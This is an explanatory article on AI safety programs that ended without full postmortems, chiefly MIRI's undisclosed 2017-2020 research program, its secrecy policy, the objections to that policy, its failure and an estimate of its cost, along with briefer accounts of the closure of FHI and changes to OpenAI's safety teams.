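# AI safety programs and organizations that ended without a full postmortem

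## How AI safety efforts end and what a postmortem should contain

AI safety is the field of research and policy concerned with preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the work deals with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines alignment more broadly in its glossary, where the intentions and values can also be those of users, particular communities or society as a whole. The report concludes that current techniques for managing AI risk are improving but insufficient.

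Universities, nonprofits and AI companies have all run alignment research programs, meaning sustained lines of work with their own staff, budget and theory of how they will succeed. Some of those programs have ended. *Map of AI Safety v2* describes the "graveyard" where AISafety.com, a website that maps the field, lists discontinued projects. It is much easier to learn from such a list that a project ended than why it ended or whether anyone should try it again.

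The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on alignment. Its staff called much of their research "deconfusion", meaning work that makes it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense. In 2017 MIRI started new research directions. In 2018, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it made much of its research "nondisclosed by default", so staff kept results internal unless they explicitly decided to release them. In December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, said that the project he had been most excited about had largely failed.

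The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years, and brought in philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study large questions about humanity's future, including AI. His work there included a 2011 paper on information hazards, the risks of spreading true information. According to FHI's website, the Faculty of Philosophy decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

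### Four kinds of ending

MIRI dropped a program but continued as an organization. In such cases, the people who know most about the work are often still employed there and still have the files, so they are well placed to explain what happened, but they also need to keep their donors. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) says early on that progress had been limited, but it covers the budget, a new $563,000 grant and the decision to skip a formal winter fundraiser before it gets to Soares's statement. Soares named three possible causes (poor execution by MIRI, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory) and was unsure which was to blame. "Ended" may be too strong a word for the program, since a few staff kept trying to rescue the research.

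When a host closes an organization, as Oxford closed FHI, the host and the staff each know part of what happened. FHI's parting statement referred to "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Oxford's statement called the closure a difficult decision and praised the institute's contribution. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Oxford's statement a "non-statement". Former staff can give their own account, but they may never have seen the host's deliberations, and the host has little reason to publish them.

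A company can also dissolve a safety team while continuing to operate, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did with its Superalignment team in May 2024. The company then holds the records and has a large say in what its employees may publish. It can also hand the work to other teams, which makes it hard to tell whether anything has ended, and a company won't write a postmortem for a team it says still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and added OpenAI's denial a day later. Both accounts say that senior staff in existing teams now each take a subject such as biological risk or cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists. A month earlier, OpenAI had merged its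 safety and research groups under a new vice president while its head of safety left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described this change as part of a long series of departures and disbanded teams.

Finally, some projects end because they run out of money. AI Safety Support, a small group that helped newcomers enter the field, ran out while waiting for a funder's decision. By then the person running it was burnt out and no longer wanted a grant. "Lack of funds" is therefore often a true but incomplete explanation, because it leaves out why the funder hesitated and whether the staff would have continued if the money had come.

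### The five questions

Software engineers have written postmortems for years, mostly about outages. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines one as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to fix it, its root causes and the steps that should prevent a repeat. On the EA Forum, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use, *Postmortems and retrospectives* defines one more loosely as a reflection on what went well, what didn't and why, which may include lessons, data and a view on whether to run similar projects again.

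A research program differs from an outage in that there is no service to restore. What it uses up is money and years of people's work, and what it leaves behind, with luck, is knowledge, including knowledge of what doesn't work. So a postmortem of a research effort is a written account, made after the effort ends, that answers five questions:

1. What did people try?
2. What did it cost?
3. What did they find?
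4. Why did it end?
5. What should they have done differently?

Writers most easily stop too soon on the fourth question. A second Google chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, describes an outage that illustrates this. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers when part of the automated process failed, so they ran it again. The rack's machines had already gone through the process, so the list of machines to wipe came back empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased the disks of all of Google's machines of that type worldwide. Running the process twice was one cause of the outage, but the bug is a more useful answer because an engineer can fix it. A similar fault three years later did far less damage, which Google credits to the repairs that followed the first postmortem.

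That is a company's report on its own practice, and research programs mostly don't recur the way outages do, so it is only modest evidence that postmortems would help alignment research. Google's criticisms of a badly written example postmortem apply better. The example gave the length of the outage but no other number, though an informed estimate would have been better than nothing. It also blamed individuals by name and listed making humans less error-prone as one of its remedies.

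Several other documents can be mistaken for a postmortem. A closing announcement states that an effort has ended, and may or may not give reasons. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, describes how a landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced FHI's website on the day it closed. The statement gave some dates and a one-phrase cause, which it did not explain. An institutional history, such as the oral history FHI also left, covers the people, the ideas and what became of them. It may answer several of the five questions, but its author doesn't have to answer any particular one.

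A fundraising update focuses on the future and discusses the past mainly as a reason to donate. *MIRI update and fundraising case*, for instance, combined an introduction to MIRI with recent news and plans, in support of a fundraiser with a basic target of $750,000. Real documents mix these forms, so a document's title is a poor guide to what it explains. MIRI's 2020 update, for example, is part budget report and part admission of failure.

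### One project, written up twice

Suppose that three researchers spend $400,000 over two years on a detector for false answers from language models, the systems behind chatbots. The detector reads the numbers inside a model as it produces an answer and estimates whether the answer is true. The project, the people and all the figures here are invented. The team might close with an announcement:

> After two years, our project is ending. We are proud of what our small team achieved, including two papers and a well-attended workshop, and deeply grateful to everyone who supported us. Funding has become harder to find, and each of us is moving on to new work in AI safety. Our code will stay online.

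Or the team might write a postmortem:

> We tried to build a detector that tells a language model's true answers from its false ones. Three of us worked on it for 24 months and spent $400,000: $330,000 on salaries, $50,000 on computing and $20,000 on everything else. The detector was right 91% of the time on the model we developed it with, but only 54% of the time on the next model we tried, where guessing would have been right 50% of the time. We made four attempts to close the gap, all of which failed, and our notes on them are attached. Our funder saw these results and declined to renew the grant. Two of us think that was correct, but the third thinks that more varied training data would have worked. We first tested a second model in month 17, after spending about $280,000. We should have run that test in month 3, when we could have done it for about $5,000.

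Every sentence of the announcement is true. Funding had become harder for this team to find because the detector didn't work on a second model. But someone who reads only the announcement and has the same idea a year later could spend another $280,000 to reach the same 54%. The postmortem answers all five questions and records the team's disagreement, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to try varied training data.

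The postmortem is also short. The same team could have written a 60-page history, with a chapter on the workshop and a full list of publications, and left out the 54%. Length is a bad measure of how well someone has explained an ending, as the MIRI case also shows. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) covered the setback in two sentences, reporting less concrete progress than expected and, as a result, a plan to work less on these directions and look for new ones. The full update is many times longer, but a few paragraphs explain the failure, and most of the extra length concerns other research, the year's working arrangements and a possible move away from Berkeley.

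### Innocent reasons for a thin account

A thin account is weak evidence that someone has something to hide, because missing and poor reviews are common in industry. According to *Post-Project Reviews in R&D*, a survey found that companies never reviewed 80 percent of their research and development projects after completion, and most projects that companies stopped early got no analysis of why they had failed. These reviews were mostly internal, so companies had no public audience to fear. *Organizational Learning through Post-Project Reviews in R&D* (2002) attributes the weakness of the reviews that did take place to a shortage of time, attention, personal interest and ability. Those reviews dealt mostly with technical output and rarely with how people had managed the project, so they were probably weakest on what to do differently.

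Among the reasons for not publishing a full postmortem, confidentiality is the most specific to AI safety. If researchers believe that a result is an information hazard, they can't describe it without creating the risk they were worried about. Projects also have more ordinary duties of confidentiality when they close. *Deliberate Closure*, a set of teaching notes on shutting projects down, lists the security of confidential data among the matters to settle. Sometimes a fuller account exists privately. The Center for Effective Aid Policy, a charity that lobbied for better foreign aid, closed in 2024. Its public postmortem, *Center for Effective Aid Policy has shut down*, mentioned private write-ups for professionals, including an overview of the policy requests the charity had tried.

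Employment law can have a similar effect. A manager who writes that a project failed because a colleague did poor work may face a legal claim, and a departure agreement may bar both sides from discussing it. Google's engineers recommend blameless postmortems, which assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. This works in a company with thousands of engineers, but in a team of three, readers can work out who "the person responsible for testing" was even if the postmortem doesn't name them.

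Exhaustion is another reason postmortems go unwritten. The head of AI Safety Support kept the post announcing its indefinite pause brief, expecting that waiting to write a longer explanation would mean never writing one. Often nobody is left to write a postmortem because the contracts have ended, the former staff have new employers, and no one will pay for a month of writing about the old organization.

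None of these reasons excuses every omission, though. An information hazard can explain missing results, but hardly a missing budget. Legal caution explains why an account leaves out names. Exhaustion explains silence in the first months better than it does five years later, although by then fading memory makes an accurate account harder to write. Kransdorff (1996), in *Using the benefits of hindsight*, warned that managers recall events selectively and are rarely neutral, which is a reason to trust notes from the time over later recollection.

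### Outcome bias and selective accounting

Hindsight also distorts the judgment of anyone who reads a postmortem. Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the people who made it knew at the time. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports experiments on this bias using medical decisions and gambles. The invented team's 17-month wait looks foolish because the detector failed on the second model, but if the detector had worked, the same wait might have looked like focus. The fair criticism is that a $5,000 test was a cheap precaution in month 3, whatever the result.

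Selective accounting means examining some past decisions closely and others hardly at all, for reasons unrelated to how much anyone could learn from them. A field would be doing this if its members examined their rivals' failures in detail and ignored those of their friends and funders. Uneven attention alone isn't proof of selective accounting, since a program that cost millions deserves more scrutiny than one that cost $400,000, and some efforts can't be discussed as freely as others.

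## MIRI's undisclosed research program and the case for secrecy, 2017 to 2019

MIRI began a new research program in 2017 and announced a secrecy policy in 2018. People often conflate the two, but they are distinct from each other and from the mathematical work MIRI was already known for. On 30 April 2017, MIRI published a strategy update and a notice that it wanted to hire software engineers. According to the update, *2017 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI, 2017), staff planned to explore some "very preliminary" directions in safety research and to keep that work private at least through late 2017. They would decide in the fall how much effort to put into it and whether to make any of the projects public.

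The policy followed almost nineteen months later, on Thanksgiving Day 2018. Soares (2018) announced that most of MIRI's research was now nondisclosed by default, and that staff would usually release a result only if they expected a specific benefit to safety. He signed the post but noted that colleagues had written parts of it.

The older work is the Agent Foundations agenda, which MIRI first published in 2014. MIRI's mathematicians wanted to explain how an AI system should reason given that it is part of the world it reasons about. Such a system is much smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and it may have to reason about itself. Textbook theories of decision-making instead treat an agent as if it stood outside its world. The mathematicians continued this work throughout the period and published some of it. In its review of 2018, MIRI named "Embedded Agency", an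 introduction to these problems by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, as its biggest publication in this line, and also listed many shorter posts.

It is a little unclear how much of Agent Foundations the policy covered. In a fundraising post a few days after the announcement, MIRI (2018) described nondisclosure as a policy for the new directions. The review of 2018 described it as a policy for MIRI's research overall. The broader description seems more accurate, since more of that year's research stayed private than Garrabrant, who led Agent Foundations, had expected.

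### What MIRI was trying to build

The new directions grew out of ideas that Soares, Benya Fallenstein and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had come up with separately. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work in about 2015. Soares described the themes without giving technical details. The most ambitious was a search for new foundations for optimization in place of gradient descent.

Optimization here means an automated search for something that scores well, and gradient descent is the search behind nearly all modern machine learning. A neural network contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. The procedure works out which way to nudge each parameter so that the loss falls fastest, nudges them all slightly, and repeats. In symbols, each step replaces the parameters θ with

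θ − η∇L(θ)

where L is the loss, ∇L(θ) is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises most steeply) and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Take a toy network with a single parameter w and a loss of (w − 3)². If w starts at 0 and η is 0.1, the gradient is −6, so the first step moves w to 0.6. The next moves it to 1.08, and further steps creep up on 3, where the loss is zero.

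The method works without anyone knowing beforehand that the answer is 3, which is its great strength and also the source of MIRI's worry. With billions of parameters, the procedure finds numbers that score well without revealing how the network uses them. Soares compared this to evolution, which selected genes for how well they spread and produced people who like ice cream and video games and who use birth control. By analogy, a trained system might pursue a goal that merely happened to accompany a low loss during training. He thought that an advanced system built on today's principles would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made current systems much more robust.

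MIRI wanted a method that was as broadly applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start, even if it was slow, expensive, or hard to use. Soares warned that the algorithms under study wouldn't be able to distinguish pictures of cats from other pictures anytime soon, and he guessed that most outsiders would see the work as only of academic interest. He also acknowledged that there are many foolish ways to try to develop such a method.

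Soares also hoped to find parts of cognition that people could follow *as cognition*. Programmers wrote the symbols and rules of older AI systems by hand, so anyone could read the reasoning, but the systems coped badly with the messy real world. Neural networks cope much better, but nobody can simply read them. Soares wanted something legible that stayed connected to what happens below the level of symbols, without returning to hand-written rules. MIRI also planned experiments on specific alignment problems deeper than any yet put into software. Soares didn't name these problems or say which parts of cognition he had in mind. Perhaps the most concrete question in the post, from its recruiting pitch, is whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper bound on how much optimization is happening inside an optimizer.

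The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that gives every piece of a program a type, such as "whole number" or "list of words", and rejects programs whose pieces don't fit together. Logicians also use type theory, the mathematics behind such systems, to write proofs. Haskell appealed to MIRI because high-level abstractions would let researchers reason coherently about the systems they built. In November 2018 MIRI hired Edward Kmett, who maintains many of the libraries that Haskell programmers rely on. Its hiring needs had changed since the time when, according to Soares, it only knew how to speed up its research with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". Bourgon, then its chief operating officer, described 2017 as a transitional year in which new projects came to depend much more on hands-on programming.

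When MIRI shared the announcement on LessWrong, two readers raised doubts about its substance in the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018). Charlie Steiner pointed out that any model able to recognize cats will be complicated, whatever it is built from. The most he could imagine was arranging the complexity into reusable units, each about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. John Maxwell thought that MIRI was using "optimization" for two different activities: finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, as gradient descent does, and changing one's surroundings to suit one's preferences, as an agent does. He argued that the algorithms for the two have little in common. If he was right, a new foundation for one might not have helped MIRI much in understanding the other.

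Outsiders had little evidence for judging whether any of this was working. Soares conceded that the evidence was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He was still optimistic, saying that nobody at MIRI expected the research to fail soon and that some hoped it would open a way to attack the entire list of basic alignment problems. He mentioned one specific by-product of the new directions, his solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an AI system could trust the successors it builds. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", but he hadn't published it by the end of 2019.

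MIRI described the program's progress in 2018 as steady and significant but considerably slower than staff would have liked, in part because of the usual difficulties of software development. It reported spending about $2.1 million across the whole organization in 2017 and just over $3.75 million in 2018. An annual review of AI safety charities, written by one donor for others, put the 2019 figure at $6 million. Some of the increase went to expenses other than research. In 2018 MIRI spent about $300,000 on securing and fitting out a new office, and a good deal more on workshops meant to attract recruits. It broke down its costs by type, such as staff and office space, but never by line of research, so the totals show only the most the program could have cost.

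### Soares's case for secrecy

Soares wanted to explain how he thought about the decision, not to give an argument that would lead any rational person in his place to do the same. His reasons still matter because they determined what outsiders could later learn.

Much of MIRI's argument was that it needed to work quickly. Its staff expected that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would probably lead to an existential catastrophe if developers reached it by brute force and didn't understand the result. In 2017 MIRI reported that its researchers had somewhat raised their odds of AGI arriving by 2035, though they still thought it quite likely to take longer. Explaining the research would take time away from doing it, and they didn't know how much time they had. Soares added that most people working on AGI safety were already putting their effort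 into outreach, or choosing research problems partly to draw others in, so MIRI would do more good by working directly on the hardest questions.

In 2017, MIRI said that the benefits of writing up results, including what researchers learned by doing so, would often outweigh the time it took them. By 2018, however, Soares was treating exposition as a secondary priority and expected insights to come faster without it.

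Soares also thought that MIRI's half-formed ideas were of little use to other people. He compared them to the work of Michael Faraday, who discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena but could pass on his intuitions only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those intuitions in a few equations. Most scientists did well to skip the notes and wait for the equations, and Soares believed that MIRI was still writing the notes. Engineers weren't using MIRI's best-known theoretical result, logical induction, which is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why MIRI had written them.

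This argument is convincing for the average machine learning engineer, but less so for the few people elsewhere who were working on the same confusions and for whom the notes might have been the most useful thing available. Soares admitted that the policy would hurt collaboration with them, and he considered this a real drawback. He had little to offer them beyond an invitation to get in touch or apply for a job.

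One argument for secrecy, which surprised some readers, was that expecting to publish can inhibit researchers' thinking. They may avoid having an insight about alignment if they know it might also help someone build more powerful AI. According to Soares, many at MIRI did this, himself included. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a long and irritating process, people reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. The policy let researchers discuss ideas with colleagues before asking whether the ideas were safe to share with the world. Soares wrote that this helped even when the fears turned out to be silly.

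David Manheim, commenting under Bensinger's post, recognized the effect from a similar problem in biosecurity. People who try to prevent biological attacks can't discuss their work openly because it might give attackers ideas, and he thought that having to separate what you think from what you say was a real drawback. The evidence from MIRI, however, consists of researchers' reports about their own thinking, and some of those researchers helped choose the policy. Freer thinking also doesn't guarantee better results, because people who don't worry about what outsiders will make of an idea could produce more mistakes as well as more new ideas.

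Finally, there was the risk that successful alignment research would make AI more capable. Soares explained this with two pieces of mathematics.

One example is interval arithmetic. An ordinary program that calculates a square root returns a single number, which may be slightly off because computers round. A program that uses interval arithmetic takes a lower and an upper bound and returns two bounds that are certain to contain the true answer. Given a quantity between 4 and 9, it returns the interval from 2 to 3. This makes the calculation slower, and the only reason to do it is to be sure how large the error could be. Someone who discovers interval arithmetic has found a safer way to calculate, with no risk of speeding up neural networks. If alignment research produces ideas like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

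If a good theory of alignment turned out to be like probability theory, publishing it might bring dangerous AI closer along with the means to control it. Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. A mathematician who published the basic theorems could hardly have foreseen this. Probability theory won't sort pictures of cats by itself, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability.

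Nobody can tell at the time which kind of idea they have found, because the uses of an insight may take five or ten years to appear. Soares concluded that MIRI should be conservative about releasing anything and accept "potentially very long delays".

The contrast shows that harmful spillover is possible, but not that it is likely. Pure theory has had unexpected uses often enough to make the possibility credible. Soares called spillover "quite plausible" and gave no number. Much the same could be said of almost any basic research into how minds or machines reason, so the argument sets no clear limit on what should be kept secret.

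The argument for secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the need for haste. If AGI is close and will come from deep learning, MIRI's theory has little time to influence how capable AI becomes, so publishing is less dangerous when speed matters most. Soares recognized this, but he answered that people at MIRI disagreed about how close AGI was, and he wasn't comfortable with a course of action that would be safe only if AGI came soon.

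Soares worried mainly about what would happen if the research succeeded. He thought capability gains were plausible if MIRI found the concepts that make clear thinking about alignment possible. By that reasoning, describing a direction that led nowhere would be much less dangerous, though perhaps not harmless, since a failed project can leave useful tools behind.

### The costs that MIRI expected

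Soares listed the drawbacks himself. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, because publishing less meant fewer chances to try working with people. Researchers elsewhere would get less help from MIRI's insights, and MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and remote scholars. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work was worth supporting. Keeping secrets would also be a social and practical nuisance in itself.

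He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would try to offset some of the harm to recruiting, mostly through workshops for computer scientists, and he wasn't very worried about MIRI being less helpful to others. He thought MIRI would probably bear the rest in full. MIRI had held off for years because of these drawbacks, but outreach now seemed less like its particular strength and money was less of a constraint.

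Donors kept giving, at least at first. Within days of the announcement, MIRI was asking for up to $1.2 million, and by the end of the fundraiser 345 donors had given $946,981, above the basic target of $500,000. MIRI reported that over the whole of 2018, donations fell by 12 percent and the number of new donors by 27 percent. These declines are little evidence of the policy's effect, because it applied for only the last few weeks of the year and because a boom in cryptocurrency prices had brought in unusually large gifts in 2017.

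MIRI had aimed to add ten research staff over 2018 and 2019. It added three in 2018 and then expected to reach six to eight by the end of 2019. It's hard to say how much secrecy affected recruiting, because good programmers in Berkeley had many other offers.

Soares's list of drawbacks omits the possibility that, if the new directions failed in private, researchers elsewhere could spend years on the same ideas without knowing that anyone had tried them. He mentioned duplicated effort only in connection with findings that others might rediscover while MIRI withheld them.

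### Objections and replies before December 2020

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* identified MIRI as the first group in the field to stop openly publishing all of its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step seemed useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences. OpenAI had an interest in those consequences because its own charter predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

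The hope was reasonable, but the step wouldn't generate much data on its own. Someone would have to record whether closed research went faster than open research and eventually tell people. MIRI announced no plan to do either, and the people best placed to see the consequences had promised not to talk about the work.

The most practical complaints came from people at the start of their careers. In the discussion that Bensinger had opened, Donald Hobson observed that many future researchers were still students, who decide whether they're suited to the field by reading existing research. He said that rough scraps would be enough, once MIRI was confident that they were safe, because dedicated students would read them even if they weren't formal papers. Another commenter, TurnTrout, was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects on the world and feared duplicating insights that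 MIRI already had. He understood MIRI's reasons and thought the policy might even be for the best, but said it would be frustrating.

Duplicated work can be useful. Maxwell cited a NASA practice in which three teams independently write the same software and the spacecraft follows the majority when the versions disagree, since all three are unlikely to have a bug in the same place. He thought separate alignment teams could protect the field in a similar way. This is a fair but incomplete reply to TurnTrout, because NASA's method requires comparing the three versions, and nobody outside MIRI could compare their work with research they weren't allowed to see.

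Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, was among the policy's more sympathetic readers. He thought it was a very bad strategy for outreach and building a field, but sensible for a group that cared only about research progress over the next few years. He especially liked the emphasis on solitude, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working alone had taught him to trust his own judgment.

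The donor who wrote the annual charity review raised a harder objection, that donors would struggle to judge work outsiders couldn't read. The reviewer didn't want to push researchers into publishing to raise money, because they might reveal something dangerous. But the 2018 edition, written about a month after the announcement, listed other reasons a group might publish nothing. It might have failed to produce anything worth publishing, enjoy believing that it has exciting secrets, or be doing something bad and not want to get caught. The 2019 edition repeated the list and added that history has many examples of talented, reclusive teams that spent years on pointless work.

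The reviewer suggested, as a partial remedy, that large donors could read the secret research and vouch for it to smaller donors. MIRI had not publicly disclosed any such arrangement.

Another researcher, who published most of their MIRI-funded work, replied that secrecy needn't disqualify an organization. The researcher argued that donors could judge it by its public output alone and treat the hidden part like a charity's overheads. This works well enough when the hidden part is small, but at MIRI it was the part that staff were most excited about.

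In a long reply to the 2019 edition, Pace doubted that openness had ever provided much of a check. Most academics and companies had taken no interest in MIRI's research even when they could read it, and the few outsiders who did engage, such as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, mostly said they didn't see why it would work. Pace couldn't follow most of the mathematics, so he had always based his support on whether MIRI's leaders thought clearly. He also didn't think MIRI was using secrecy to hide a lack of results, because it had been just as cautious when it had them. It had spent almost six months deciding whether to publish logical induction. He also mentioned the tiling agents solution, which he was willing to take on trust.

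The history of logical induction also supports publishing, though. Another commenter reminded Pace that the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, had examined MIRI's research and given it a substantial grant because it liked the logical induction paper. Pace agreed, and recalled that the funder had thought poorly of MIRI's earlier work. Outside scrutiny had been rare, but it had changed a major donor's mind, which could happen only because there was a paper to read. Pace hoped that MIRI would still write up a few clear results for this sort of reason.

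They also disagreed about how to interpret MIRI's statement that its progress in 2019 was slower than expected. The reviewer gave it little weight, arguing that such statements mostly reflect how much of a salesman the writer is. Pace replied that someone trying to impress donors would hardly have volunteered bad news. He seems right that this counted in favor of MIRI's honesty. But donors couldn't tell from "slower than expected" whether the program needed another year or would never work.

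Pace wrote that without these yearly statements he would have found it hard to plan around MIRI at all, because he might learn after five years that its staff had increasingly come to see the research as doomed. About a year later, MIRI announced that the program had largely failed.

### What MIRI promised to explain later

In principle, the secrecy was temporary. Soares accepted that the findings would have to reach the people who build AI to do any good. He expected to share them once MIRI's understanding was much more distilled, or sooner if a trustworthy project with good security habits asked for them. MIRI might tell the public, or only other closed research groups. He argued that MIRI's future staff would be better placed to decide, though he recognized that waiting would leave others less time to build on the work.

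He set no date for any of this and named nobody outside MIRI who would check on it. In 2017, staff had at least planned to review the privacy in a particular season. The 2018 policy had no scheduled review, and because it kept research private by default, MIRI could keep everything private without making another decision.

The policy also ended one of MIRI's better practices. For several years staff had published predictions of their research progress on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and later scored themselves. In 2017, for example, MIRI reported that for two years running it had predicted a 3 for research on making AI systems tolerant of errors and scored a 1 both times. Even then, the scores covered only public work. After 2018 MIRI stopped making the predictions because it couldn't foresee what it would disclose. That was a fair reason to stop scoring the public results as if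 they represented all of its work. Staff could have made predictions about the private work and sealed them for later release, but MIRI announced no such predictions.

Soares wrote at length about what to do with insights that proved valuable, but didn't say what MIRI would publish if the new directions failed. He didn't promise a postmortem or rule one out. His reasons for secrecy apply mainly to two of the five questions, what people tried and what they found, and much less to the other three.

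## How MIRI's program ended and what has been said since, 2020 to 2026

In December 2019, MIRI's leaders still expected the undisclosed program to succeed. In that winter's fundraising post, MIRI (2019) reported that Soares thought the year had gone more slowly than expected, but that he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt a little less confused each week. He and his colleagues would get stuck on something they wanted to do, stare at the problem for hours, and then realize they had been thinking about it wrongly.

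His example was order theory, the mathematics of arrangements in which some things come before others and some pairs can't be ranked. Researchers might notice that it was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. They would then find that parts of their frameworks were the same, which would make the whole simpler.

Feeling less confused is hard for anyone else to check. Researchers can feel less confused when they are close to a solution, but also when they are tidying up a theory that will never solve anything. Soares was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own thinking, because he had expected exciting results sooner, though he still expected them "reasonably soon".

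MIRI planned to keep growing. It had added eight research staff in two years, and a ninth, due in February, would bring the team to 20. It hoped to add around ten more by the end of 2021. It expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020 and asked donors for $1 million.

A year later, Soares wrote in a statement included in Bourgon's annual update that the project had "largely failed". According to MIRI (2020), he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to keep putting their main efforts into it.

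By that definition, the failure was two people's judgment about where to spend their time. Soares mentioned no proof that the approach couldn't work and no bad experimental result. His statements of 2019 and 2020 are compatible, since someone can make steady progress and still conclude that it is too slow. But Bourgon's only explanation of the change was that senior staff had become more pessimistic after pushing the work further. Outsiders can't tell whether they changed their minds because of one bad result or because another year had passed without a good one.

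One LessWrong user misread the update to mean that MIRI was giving up its approach to the foundations of agency. A MIRI employee replied that the organization was scaling back only the directions it had started in 2017, and that Agent Foundations would continue.

### Three possible causes and a deadline

Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Anyone deciding whether to try the approach again would need to know which. If MIRI executed the work poorly, a better-run team might succeed with the same ideas. If the subject is very hard, even a well-run team would need much more time or talent. If the theory was wrong, nobody should repeat the attempt.

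The update contains one weak sign of poor execution. Many staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought it might be possible to rescue the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in MIRI's approach. This is weak evidence because people who have spent three years on a theory tend to keep believing in it. The causes can also overlap, since a mistake in execution may take years to show in a hard subject.

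Even a short technical history would help to distinguish poor execution from a flawed theory. Suppose the researchers designed six experiments and finished only two because the software kept breaking. That would suggest poor execution. If they finished all six and the results contradicted the theory's predictions, the problem would more likely be the theory. These numbers are invented, and the update doesn't give real ones.

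Soares was clearer about why MIRI stopped than about why the project failed. He thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. To use invented numbers again, a program that needs 20 more years at its present pace will finish too late if AGI is 15 years away, even if its theory is sound and its staff excellent. Someone who expected AGI much later could reasonably have carried on, so whether MIRI was right to stop depends partly on forecasts that the update didn't include.

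It also depends on what else the staff could do. MIRI's leaders had no replacement ready and remained pessimistic about most of the other alignment proposals they had seen. They were considering whether to house several approaches, commit to a new one after a period of exploration, or use some of the program's insights in another form in later plans. Bourgon answered that trying to rescue the program would take time away from looking for something better. That is reasonable, although it assumes that something better existed.

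### The staff and the other hidden research

Bourgon said, without giving names or numbers, that some people on the program were leaving MIRI because it was moving away from work that suited them. Others were trying to rescue the 2017 research, and the rest had turned to different experiments.

MIRI's tax filings give a rough idea of how many people left. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page that collects the filings, lists non-executive salaries and wages of $3.7 million in 2020, $3.5 million in 2021 and $3.0 million in 2022. This drop of about a fifth over two years looks more like a gradual contraction than a mass layoff. But payroll is an imperfect guide to headcount because it also changes with individual salaries.

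The rescue attempt continued for some time. MIRI later reported that in 2021 and 2022 it gave smaller-scale support to both Agent Foundations and the research it had begun in 2017. It didn't report how the rescue attempt turned out.

The failed program had been MIRI's largest focus for several years, but staff had run many other research programs alongside it, and most of that work was also nondisclosed by default. In the 2020 update, Bourgon named two public projects as the most interesting of the year. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describes an agent without assuming in advance where the agent stops and the world begins. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. Bourgon warned that the public work was unrepresentative of MIRI's research as a whole. Other nondisclosed programs may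 have ended since then without any announcement.

### How much the program cost

MIRI hasn't published the program's cost, but it is possible to put rough bounds on it. By its own reports, MIRI spent about $11.85 million from 2017 to 2019 and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, for a total of about $19.25 million. The 2020 figure was above MIRI's main estimate largely because of the pandemic and the cost of relocating staff. The tax filings add up to $19.55 million, so there is little doubt about the totals.

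It is difficult to decide what share of each year's total to assign to the program, so every share in the table below is an assumption. In the low case, the work was a small experiment in 2017 and later took up a quarter of MIRI's resources, which could still make it the largest of many programs. In the high case, it eventually took up 70 percent. Both cases include a proportional part of rent, administration and recruiting.

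| Year | Total spending ($ million) | Low share (assumed) | Low cost ($ million) | High share (assumed) | High cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.10 | 5% | 0.11 | 30% | 0.63 |
| 2018 | 3.75 | 20% | 0.75 | 60% | 2.25 |
| 2019 | 6.00 | 25% | 1.50 | 70% | 4.20 |
| 2020 | 7.40 | 25% | 1.85 | 70% | 5.18 |
| Total | 19.25 | | 4.2 | | 12.3 |

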